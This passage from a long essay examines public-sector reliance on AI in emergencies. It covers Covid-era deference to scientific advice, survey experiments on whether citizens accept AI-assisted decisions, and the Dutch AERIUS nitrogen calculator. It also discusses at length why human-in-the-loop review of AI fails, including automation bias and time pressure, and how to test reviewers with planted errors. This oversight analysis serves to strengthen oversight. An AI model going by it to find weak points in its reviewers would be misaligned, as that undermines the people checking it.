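Time limits also don't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as breaching a levee. An agency could let the program act freely when mistakes are easy to reverse, and otherwise require a person to judge its reasons. This would slow down some of the most urgent decisions, which is a real drawback. But the officials at Birds Point had hours to decide, and many irreversible choices leave at least a few minutes.

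Early mistakes need a separate safeguard because they tend to last. Paulus and colleagues (2022) found that people in crises often fail to correct decisions that were biased at the start. A machine could make this worse if its first estimate determines where people look next. If it wrongly rates a valley as safe, nobody goes there, no reports of damage come back, and the rating stays unchanged. A second team should therefore start again from the original data at fixed intervals, without seeing the machine's current estimate, and send somebody to a few of the places the machine has not flagged.

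Finally, a review after the emergency needs a record of what the program recommended, what information it had and what officials did. Without that record, an agency would find it hard to tell whether a recommendation was sound or only happened to turn out well.

### "Following the science" in 2020

The British government's response to Covid-19 is the best-documented test of these arguments. Its main source of scientific advice was SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, whose job was to advise ministers and not to decide for them. Epidemic models informed much of the debate, and ministers repeatedly said that they were "following the science". Taken literally, this would be deference. (It would be deference to scientists who used models, so the case says more about experts than about machines acting alone.)

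The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, published in November 2025, found the phrase misleading. As East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces the findings, the phrase gave the impression that decisions rested solely on advice from SAGE, when the government also received economic and social advice through a much more opaque process. The Inquiry thinks this impression may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some of the experts suffered. So the public blamed scientists for choices that ministers had made. John Edmunds, a member of SAGE, thought politicians were trying to hide behind the scientists, according to Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice. That is a campaign group, and Edmunds was defending his fellow scientists, but the Inquiry's finding is consistent with his view.

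Ministers followed the advice only some of the time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government lifted most restrictions in England on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk. In the autumn it imposed weak restrictions despite warnings. The Inquiry believes that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened or even prevented the second national lockdown in November. These findings support deferring to the advice on factual questions, since ministers would have done better to take the warnings about infections more seriously.

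Britain's experience in March 2020 is a much weaker argument for deference. The country was testing too few people to show how far the virus had spread, and by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than earlier estimated. According to the BBC, Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, admitted that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. A minister who deferred completely to the scientists in early March would have made the same mistake.

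Delay mattered. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and it cites modelling that puts the difference at about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. That estimate can't be checked directly, but even if the true figure was half as large, the third premise of the argument for deference would be well supported. The premise doesn't settle whose advice a government should act on quickly when the advisers are still finding out that they were wrong.

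The Inquiry praised SAGE's advice as high in quality but found that it was less effective because the government hadn't clearly stated its objectives. Specialists in infectious disease also dominated SAGE, and the BBC noted that there was no formal way to assess harm to mental health or education, or the effects of deprivation. If a model counts infections and hospital beds and nobody counts lost schooling, ministers can end up pursuing the aim that was measured without anyone having chosen it.

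The governments that debated ends properly were not the fastest to act. The UK Cabinet was often left out of decisions, while the Welsh Cabinet was fully involved and mostly decided by consensus. Yet Wales received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and didn't start its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. In Scotland, a small group of ministers held most of the power, and quick local restrictions that autumn helped it avoid a nationwide lockdown. The countries differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that wide discussion causes delay. But it does suggest that wide participation and timely decisions don't necessarily go together.

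The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations try to improve the advice ministers receive and make it easier to see what they do with it. The Inquiry recommends that SAGE recruit experts openly and that scientific, economic and social advice be published during an emergency. If people could read all three kinds of advice, ministers would find it much harder to avoid responsibility for a decision by saying they were "following the science".

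### Do the AI gains of 2026 change the argument?

AI systems improved so quickly in 2026 that an objection based on what they can't do may be out of date within months. Whether this changes the case for deferring to them has two reasonable answers.

One argument for deferring is that refusing help from a better machine also harms people. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives. In the evacuation example, checking the program did more harm than good once its error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%. Chess provides a real example. Danaher, writing when teams of humans and computers played the best chess, reports that top players could be a liability on such teams because they second-guessed the computer too often. As machines improve, more officials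 may likewise make results worse by second-guessing them.

Better machines would also weaken some older arguments against rule by experts. Rost discusses the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that no group of people had the knowledge and virtue to act as guardians for everyone else. A sufficiently capable machine might have the knowledge. If it did, anyone who opposed guardians only because they would be incompetent would have to change their mind.

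The other answer is that the gains don't change the argument, because the main objections don't assume that machines perform badly. People disagree about which village to flood, whereas everyone accepts that the aim of chess is to win. Engin and colleagues strongly criticize governments that turn down useful systems, but for reasons of accountability they also defend a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however good the machine is. Abiri's point that good performance doesn't guarantee acceptance would hold even for a perfectly benevolent AI.

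Rost goes further and argues that a large enough gap in ability makes the problem worse. People keep an authority in check by judging its record, questioning its reasons and taking its power away. All three depend on understanding what the authority is doing, so they weaken together if a machine's abilities far exceed people's. The argument is philosophical, has no experimental evidence, and concerns a hypothetical superintelligence. But a mild version of the problem could affect an ordinary county. As with the Maeslant barrier, experience alone would hardly ever reveal a failure rate of one in 1,000, so the county would have to rely on someone else's estimate.

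The first answer is right about facts, because a better forecaster deserves more trust in its forecasts, and an agency that ignores it out of pride may get people killed. The second is right about ends, because the gains of 2026 are no new reason to let a program choose between Cairo and the farmland. Even on facts, developers keep replacing their models as the technology rapidly improves, so an agency may end up trusting a new model because an old one did well.

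## Do citizens accept decisions made with AI?

The public may reject a decision made with AI even when officials have good reasons to use it. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions. When they described a specific decision, in which an AI proposed sites for wind turbines and officials approved them, people rated it about as highly as one made without AI, except that they felt they had less of a say.

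### An experiment on wind turbines

Lünich and his colleagues surveyed 1,205 Germans online between 22 July and 3 August 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They used quotas to keep the sample close to the population in age, gender and education. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and questions beforehand so that they couldn't quietly change them to suit the data.

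The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four vignettes to read, each a short text describing an imaginary situation. In two of them, an AI like WindGISKI proposed the sites using technical and geographical data, local demographics, and figures on local acceptance of wind power. In the other two, a citizens' council chose the sites after residents had discussed them. The regional authority had to approve the sites in every version. One vignette of each type also had a security frame, a quotation in which Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, called energy a weapon in an economic conflict.

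Participants then rated the process from 1 to 5. For input legitimacy, they said whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput legitimacy, they said whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Output legitimacy had two measures: whether the process would achieve its goals, such as a secure energy supply, and whether participants accepted and agreed with the decision.

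| Rating | Council's lead over the AI, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Throughput legitimacy | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Output: achieving the goals | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Output: agreeing with the decision | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 |

The confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Only the council's lead on input is clearly different from zero, and it is small (a standardised effect of 0.12). If you picked one reader of each arrangement at random, the one who had read about the council would give the higher input rating about 57% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. Neither arrangement scored well on input. Without the security frame, the council averaged 2.98 and the AI 2.76, both just below the middle of the scale.

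There was no detectable difference in throughput, and the interval is narrow enough to make a gap of much more than a tenth of a point unlikely in either direction.

Participants' existing attitudes to wind power mattered far more than who chose the sites. Those whose attitude was one point more favourable rated the decision 0.88 points higher, all else being equal. Trust in AI also mattered, mainly for those who had read about the AI. These are correlations, but a mayor who wants to know whether a town will accept turbines should probably start by asking residents for their views on wind power.

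### Did the AI cause the gap, or the council?

Lünich and colleagues warn that their two arrangements differ in more than the use of AI. The council let residents argue with each other in person, whereas the AI used their opinions only as data. German planners don't routinely use such councils, so the study compared AI with an unusually participatory form of human decision-making. The team suspects that the gap would be smaller if AI were compared with an ordinary planning office.

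An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany to judge how the European Union divides up its annual budget. In one version politicians decided alone, in another an AI did, and in a third politicians passed an AI's proposals. No version had a citizens' council, yet the hybrid decision scored 0.26 points lower on input than the politicians' decision, close to the gap in the wind experiment. So the council is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although elected politicians may also make people feel represented in a way that data can't. The participants were volunteers, and 59% had a university-level education, so they don't represent the German public.

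Unlike the wind experiment, the budget experiment also tested an AI that made decisions without anyone's approval. It scored lower than the politicians on every measure, by 0.49 points on input, 0.35 on throughput, 0.22 on achieving the goals and 0.35 on agreement with the decision. The hybrid version did not differ significantly from the politicians except on input. People in this sample apparently had little objection to an AI making proposals as long as it did not also make the decision.

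Participants saw a clearer difference between the versions in the budget experiment than in the wind experiment. When asked how automated the process was, budget participants rated it 2.11 out of 5 for the politicians and 4.16 for the hybrid. Wind participants rated the role of technical applications at about 3.2 for the council and 3.6 for the AI. The comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently, but some wind participants may barely have noticed that an AI was involved, which would make any effect of the AI look smaller than it is.

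In his master's thesis, *Can Artificial Intelligence Cut the Gordian Knot?*, van de Star (2024) objects that the EU budget is too remote from people's lives, and that the vignette left out the biased or lazy officials whom AI might improve on. In his survey of 96 Dutch university students, AI raised the perceived legitimacy of decisions when officials might misuse their discretion. This is weak evidence, but people plausibly judge an AI partly by what it replaces, and may accept it more readily in place of an official they suspect of favouritism than in place of a council of neighbours.

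### Necessity and accountability

Governments might hope that a crisis makes the public more willing to accept AI. Securitisation theory gives this some support. It holds that when leaders persuade people that an issue threatens their survival, people will tolerate measures that bypass the usual democratic rules. Lünich and his colleagues derive one prediction from this theory and also present a rival prediction.

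The necessity prediction is that people in an emergency want the problem solved quickly, care less about having a say, and so become more willing to leave work to experts and machines. The accountability prediction is that high stakes make people want somebody to blame, reasons they can inspect, and a way to object, so an AI would lose support if it seemed to blur who was responsible. Earlier experiments had mixed results. People took more advice from algorithms in some experiments where their surroundings were unpredictable, but preferred human advisers in others where they faced risky financial decisions. The team therefore didn't predict which effect would be stronger.

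The council's lead on input should have shrunk among people who read Habeck's words if necessity dominated, and grown if accountability did. It grew by 0.02 points, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.25, and the changes on the other measures weren't statistically significant either. The lead was only 0.22 points without the security frame, so the frame could have nearly eliminated it or doubled it, and the experiment doesn't refute either prediction. The researchers would have needed about four times as many participants to measure this change as precisely as the lead itself.

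The frame was also weak. When asked how large a part a threat to national security played in the decision, people who had read the quotation answered 3.3 or 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 or 2.8 among those who hadn't. In the summer of 2022, Germans already had good reason to see energy as a security issue, even without a minister saying so. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the question measures whether people noticed the reference to security, not whether they felt threatened.

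They also suggest the result may reflect democratic resilience, meaning citizens stay loyal to established procedures in a crisis. This is hard to accept, because a citizens' council isn't an established procedure in German planning, and participants didn't reject the AI. Their practical advice has better support, as they found no sign that a minister can win acceptance for an AI system by calling its task a matter of national security.

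Research on emergencies without AI doesn't settle the question. The political scientists Lowande and Rogowski ran an experiment with more than 8,000 American adults during the Covid-19 pandemic and found no evidence that people judged policies differently when a president imposed them unilaterally. The Loop's *When do citizens tolerate democratic violations?* reports that people in Hungary preferred public health specialists to shape emergency policy even if elected politicians had little say, whether the imagined death rate was rising or falling. This looks like a general preference for experts, whereas the necessity prediction requires a preference that grows as the emergency worsens.

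*What determines public support for algorithmic governance solutions (AGS) in an autocracy?* reports on a March 2025 survey of 3,124 people in Kazakhstan, 78.1% of whom initially approved of algorithmic governance systems. Support rose when the researchers presented the systems as an answer to corruption or Islamic fundamentalism. The corruption result fits the idea that people compare automated systems with the way decisions are made now. But people in an autocracy may hesitate to criticise a government project in a survey, so the 78.1% is probably too high.

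### Warnings and evacuations

Disaster warnings test what people accept in an emergency more directly than decisions about where to put turbines. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI. When both gave the same warning, trust rose further, as did people's intention to protect themselves. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. People might therefore follow an AI's exaggerated warning even if they don't trust the AI much.

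Most vignettes describe automated systems that work correctly. *To run or not to run*, a 2025 conference abstract, outlines an experiment in which some participants see a hurricane alert with the wrong shelter address, from either an AI or a person. The researchers expected participants to judge the mistake more harshly when it came from the AI, but the abstract reports no results. The prediction is worth testing because any warning system will eventually make a mistake in public.

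What people learn about a system can also affect whether they accept it. In the experiment behind *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), descriptions of AI's benefits raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell when participants also read about risks, such as the difficulty of contesting an AI's decision. Good ratings for a new system may therefore fall after the first critical newspaper report. Openness may help somewhat. The Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes research in Britain and the United States in which people trusted crisis messages more when the sender disclosed the use of AI and stressed that humans oversaw it.

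Officials may also misjudge the public if they go by their colleagues' views. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2021 survey in Melbourne in which support for AI in disaster management was higher among public-sector workers, including those in the emergency services. People over 55 were sceptical, particularly about letting AI assess damage or plan the recovery. One remedy is to ask residents early. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) describes how researchers in Los Angeles County asked people about a proposed app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. They asked before anyone had built the model and turned the answers into design requirements. The study didn't measure whether people would accept a decision based on the app, but residents could still change what it would do.

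All of these results may become outdated quickly. The wind experiment predates the widespread use of generative AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after that change. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%, and average acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios. The scenarios included hiring and the release of prisoners, which are very different from wind farm planning. But if attitudes to planning moved in the same direction, the 2022 ratings overstate acceptance today.

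### Approving a vignette and accepting a loss

No participant in the wind experiment had a turbine built next to their home, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that you accept a wind farm than to live beside one for twenty years. According to research that Lünich and colleagues cite, half of Germans generally accept onshore wind farms, but only 35% accept one within 500 metres of their home.

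A national average is also a poor guide to the views of the people a decision harms. Wind turbines supply electricity to many people and disturb a few, so most ratings in a sample spread across Germany come from people who would benefit. A site could have 95% approval in such a sample even if every respondent living next to it objected.

In a real emergency, many people also miss information that every participant in a vignette study receives. *Awareness and Action* (2025), a study of Hurricane Ian in Florida in 2022, found that 44% of respondents under an evacuation order didn't know about it. Trust in the authorities doesn't reliably lead people to protect themselves, either. The review *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards* reports that people in Germany and Britain who distrusted the authorities were more likely to delay evacuating from floods. But in Jordan, and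 in Wenchuan in China, people who trusted the government more made fewer preparations, apparently because they felt safer.

Even a perfect measurement of acceptance wouldn't prove that a decision is legitimate. In the budget experiment, every group saw the same division of the money, but people who thought an AI had decided it alone agreed with it less. Acceptance can also be too high. Readers of the wind vignettes learned that the AI took local acceptance into account, and had to take this on trust. If a real system gave local acceptance a weight of 1%, that description would still be true and would presumably earn the same ratings, but residents could reasonably say that nobody had listened to them.

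## Does a human check keep the decision in human hands?

Participants in the wind-turbine and EU budget experiments accepted an AI's proposals almost as readily as decisions made without AI, as long as officials had to approve the proposals. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this safeguard, keeping a "human in the loop," is quickly becoming the default in American rules for government AI, from the White House's policy framework to new state laws. But an official can sign a proposal without judging it, and the paperwork can look the same as if she had.

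### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a program gives a county official a list of streets to evacuate before a flood, and she has to approve it. For her approval to be a real check, she needs time to study the list. She also needs information that didn't come from the program, such as a call from a crew at the river, because otherwise she has nothing to compare the list with. She has to know enough about floods, and about the program's weaknesses, to recognise a bad list. Finally, she needs the authority to reject it, and she must not be penalised for doing so.

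A crisis can take away all of these. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, blames tight schedules and large numbers of cases for weak oversight even in ordinary work, according to the university's Ford School (2025). If the official has 240 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour shift, she has two minutes for each. Independent information becomes scarce when gauges wash away and phone masts fail, so she may have only the program's map. Experienced staff get tired, and their replacements may never have used the system. Decisions tend to move up to a command centre, so the person who notices a mistake may no longer have the power to stop the plan.

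Refusing can be risky for the reviewer even if nobody threatens her. If she approves a bad list, she can say that she followed the system, but if she rejects a good one and people drown, she will probably take the blame alone. Agreeing is therefore safer for her, especially when many lives are at stake.

### The Isaias graphic

In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. Grist, an environmental news outlet, reports that a county emergency manager used an AI chatbot to make a graphic of where the storm might threaten the Alabama coast with a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind. He published the graphic, but it was wrong. A meteorologist told Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, about the graphic. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," she said.

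According to Myers, the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county. He checked the graphic before it went out but apparently couldn't tell that it was wrong, and it supported what he already wanted to say. Grist heard the story second-hand, and its article doesn't mention any harm from the graphic. The case shows how such a mistake can get past a person, but not how often this happens.

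It may happen more often than agencies know. Most emergency management agencies don't let employees use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread in state and local departments. Sarah Miller, who teaches emergency management at Pierce College, told Grist that people use personal accounts or free ones. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, said managers in her training sessions often show her good alerts they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. These are experts' impressions, and nobody has counted. If they are right, the bans may be making things worse, because an agency can't assign a second reviewer to work it has banned.

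Emergency managers have good reason to want help. Grist gave Sutton a real flood alert from a New Mexico county that had "breached" misspelled and left out who should leave. A model built by EM1, a startup, rewrote it in seconds with clear instructions and left blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because emergency managers can check the wording by reading it and have to supply the facts themselves. They can't tell whether a wind map is right just by reading it. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, would let a chatbot draft an alert but wants to control sending it. He will catch more mistakes that way about matters he already knows than about the weather.

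### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) attributes two kinds of error to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag.

In a well-known public administration study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found no automation bias. They showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more than the expert in all three experiments, which had 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants, respectively.

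People may have followed the algorithm and the expert equally, but too readily in both cases, so this result doesn't show that they are good at rejecting bad advice. For an agency that relies on a human check, how often reviewers catch mistakes matters more than whether they would trust a colleague as much as the algorithm.

Experiments with language models have measured this more directly. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared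 with 84.9% for physicians who received error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did have such a group. The researchers gave 45 difficult questions about food stamps to 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question that supposedly came from a chatbot. The researchers had decided beforehand which suggestions would be wrong. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds,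 which means that many of them missed questions they would probably have got right alone.

Experts don't always defer to AI so readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. When the AI's advice was wrong, the experts gave in to it more than 7% of the time, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert.

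Time pressure didn't change the 7% figure, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites older research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip checks especially when they have a lot to think about. The same paper adds that fluent explanations make language models' advice more believable, which could be a particular problem for an exhausted reviewer.

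Some laboratory results probably exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. In many of the others, paid online workers judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and had little reason to check carefully. That explanation fits the physicians less well, because diagnosis was their job, although their patients were fictional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. An agency therefore can't assume that a rate measured in a hospital applies to its flood desk.

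### Advice that fits a stereotype

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants showed selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert.

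Selective adherence can make a fair program produce unfair decisions. Suppose a program wrongly marks 10% of households in every district as likely to refuse evacuation, so that rescuers visit them last. If officials correct most of these mistakes in a wealthy district but accept them in a district they already consider difficult, rescuers will wrongly leave a larger share of households until last in the second district. An audit of the program alone would miss this disparity.

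The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. The third experiment, with civil servants, showed no sign of it. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the participants may have been unusually careful. An agency that wants to know whether its own staff adhere selectively should compare their refusals across districts or groups, not only count them.

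### Early mistakes among crisis analysts

A reviewer may notice that something is wrong and still fail to correct it. In January 2020, Paulus and colleagues brought 24 people to The Hague to handle an imaginary epidemic in three countries. All but three were experienced crisis analysts or decision-makers. They worked without AI in three groups, one for each country, using altered data from the 2014–2016 West African Ebola epidemic.

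The researchers had split the infection figures for the worst-hit district among the members of each group, so the group could see how bad the outbreak was there only by combining its files. The analysts had two and a half hours. All three groups noticed that their files differed, and one told the others, but none combined them successfully. Each group made its maps and tables from one member's incomplete data. They also overlooked that only one person in each group had figures on hospital beds.

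Decision-makers then joined the groups and had an hour to place treatment centres. Some asked whether the data was trustworthy, and the analysts admitted it had problems, but the discussion soon moved on to where the centres should go. "Indecision kills," one participant said. Finally, everyone could request more data from a list of ten summaries, five supporting their choice of priority district and five contradicting it. In the 17 responses analysed, people requested an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones.

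The sample was small, and no group worked without time pressure, so the experiment can't show that urgency caused the failure. But the participants knew their information was flawed and were in the same room as colleagues who had the missing information, and they still built on the first version. This suggests that asking a team to approve a machine's first map and correct it later is risky.

### Green's critique

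In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies can create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability when an algorithm goes wrong.

He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its form of human review works. The public would then examine the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

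Green's general claim about ability is too strong if it means that reviewers are useless. The tumour experts corrected 29 mistakes with the AI's help and kept their own judgement in most cases. His point about the burden of proof is more convincing, because agencies count on reviewers whose success rate they have never measured. Walter (2023) similarly recommends, in a policy brief, using human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that particular use. Democratic approval would take time, but an agency could seek it before the flood season.

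### When the reviewer makes things worse

A reviewer can also reject good advice. Suppose a program is right in a share p of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes but wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. The review improves accuracy only if

(1 − p) × c > p × w

If the program is right 70% of the time and the reviewer corrects half its mistakes, she can overturn up to 21% of its correct answers before she does more harm than good. If the program is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 2.6%. A reviewer who improved results last year may therefore make them worse after the program is upgraded, even if she works as before.

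Gosciak and colleagues found a gap of this kind. Caseworkers scored 49% alone and 76% with suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate, though they would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. On hard questions, they scored 22% alone and 65% when every suggestion was right. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It began when the suggestions were about 80% accurate, close to the performance of the real chatbot that inspired the study.

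Caseworkers in the same experiment followed bad suggestions and rejected good ones, so telling them to trust the chatbot more, or less, would fix one problem but worsen the other. The test was somewhat artificial because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, which they could do at work. But overrides also cause problems outside experiments. In Flint, Michigan, officials found far fewer lead pipes when they set aside a model's predictions.

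These are mistakes about facts. An agency could reasonably ask for evidence before anyone overrides a forecast, but still let officials reject a recommendation because they disagree with its aim.

### Deciding first

One way to reduce over-reliance on the machine is to require reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this works. Reviewers can then compare the two answers and examine the points where they differ.

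Deciding first doesn't give complete protection, since the tumour experts made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct judgements. The study didn't test experts who saw the AI's estimate immediately, so it can't show how many more they would have lost that way. Deciding first also takes time, and it is impossible when a satellite has produced a million images. But a flood official could take a minute to name the three districts that worry her most before she opens the program's ranking.

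### Showing uncertainty and rival options

A trial with 72 physicians supports showing people how reliable each AI answer is. The physicians, who had AI training, judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

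The true benefit could therefore be large or quite small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general figure from that of the lights. A warning light also helps only if it is usually right. If all three models are wrong about a rare kind of storm in the same way, a green light will make the wrong forecast more persuasive.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy for over-reliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase it, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If the explanation is that a street floods because the culvert is blocked, a crew can inspect the culvert, whereas three fluent paragraphs about rainfall patterns may only reassure the official.

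There is less evidence for showing reviewers rival plans, because the physicians saw ratings, not alternative diagnoses. The argument for doing so is that a reviewer who sees several plans can ask how they differ, instead of having to accept a single plan or start again. The program should show plans that differ in who bears the loss, since three versions of the same plan would give her little to choose between.

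### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch half the mistakes independently will together catch three-quarters, but if both miss the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. The groups in The Hague had several experts each, but they settled on a shared file and stopped comparing. A second reviewer should therefore work from different information and give her answer before she hears her colleague's.

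The second reviewer could be another AI, as in the trial with the warning lights. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* also proposes having several AI agents audit advice, partly because people are likely to accept it uncritically. But an AI reviewer may also accept advice too readily. *Trusting the Tool* studies whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on another program's assurances. An AI reviewer can work fast enough for a crisis, but somebody still has to test whether it catches the first system's mistakes.

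### Recording reasons

Many forms ask an official to give reasons only when she rejects a recommendation. Agreeing is therefore quicker, which gives a tired official an incentive to agree. Asking for a one-sentence reason either way would remove that incentive. It would also give the agency a recorded reason to cite if someone later sued, as happened after officials adopted a chatbot's classifications.

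None of the experiments above tested this remedy. It is plausible, given the finding that automation bias varies with accountability, but people can learn to paste the same sentence into every form. Caputo suggests random audits of officials' responses, which could reveal someone approving recommendations faster than she could read them. He would also monitor how often each official overrides the system. If she never did, or seemed to do so at random, he would take that as evidence that she wasn't exercising real oversight. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because an official who never overrides an excellent program may be doing her job well, and one may reject good recommendations just to meet a target.

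### Drills with planted errors

Planted errors solve this problem because the agency knows which answers are wrong. The two trials with physicians were in effect such drills. They show that planted errors can measure weak review, but not that practice improves review. The physicians in Pakistan were still misled by some errors after 20 hours of training.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, so an agency should run drills on its own staff and system. A county could mix 20 faulty evacuation lists with several hundred sound ones and give them to reviewers under realistic time pressure. Faulty lists should be rare, because reviewers who expect a mistake in every second list will probably look harder than those who have just approved a hundred sound ones. The county should also count the sound lists that reviewers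 reject, to get both c and w in the formula above.

Even this test would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 10 of the 20 faulty lists, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. But if they caught only one, the county would know its approval step catches very few faulty lists. It could then give reviewers more time and better information and test them again. If that failed, it would have to treat the program's lists as automatic actions and meet the conditions those require, or stop using the program to choose the streets.

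## What must a government show when its decision rests on a computed result?

An official who signs a computed list without evaluating it may satisfy her superiors, but people harmed by the decision can go to court, where a judge will ask what it rests on. Dutch judges have faced this question over a program that calculates how much nitrogen from a farm settles on a bog, and American judges now face it over text and classifications that came, or may have come, from a chatbot.

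### Nitrogen on the Peel

Ammonia from farm animals and nitrogen oxides from engines and factories carry nitrogen through the air. When it settles on a bog, it acts as a fertiliser and helps other plants crowd out the bog's own. The Dutch government found too much nitrogen in 118 of the country's 162 Natura 2000 areas, which EU law protects, according to the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017). The Raad van State, or Council of State, is the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government. Authorities can normally permit a project near such an area only if they are certain it won't damage the area. Because nitrogen travels far, a single farm or road could need an assessment for several areas. The assessments were so complex and expensive that permits stalled.

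In July 2015 the Dutch government started a nitrogen programme called PAS. It forecast the drop in nitrogen deposition as cars and barns became cleaner, and let new projects use part of that drop before it happened. Applicants entered their project's emissions into a software package called AERIUS, and its Calculator module worked out how much nitrogen would land on each protected area. A second module recorded how much of the allowed deposition earlier projects had used, and a third forecast total deposition for every hectare.

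The law required applicants and authorities to use Calculator, and its result largely determined what happened next. A project that added no more than 0.05 mol (0.7 grams) of nitrogen per hectare per year needed no permission. Between 0.05 and 1 mol, the owner usually only had to notify the authorities. Above 1 mol, the project needed a permit, and if it would increase deposition, the province had to give it some of the remaining room.

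One of the disputed permits was for a new farm in Deurne with 300 dairy cows, 70 young cattle and 320 pigs. The farm was calculated to add at most 2.99 mol of nitrogen (about 42 grams) per hectare per year to a nearby bog. In part of the Groote Peel, another bog in the area, the total in 2014 was between 1,300 and 1,600 mol. Nobody could detect an increase of about 0.2% by measuring the bog before and after, so measurements would not reveal an error in the calculation.

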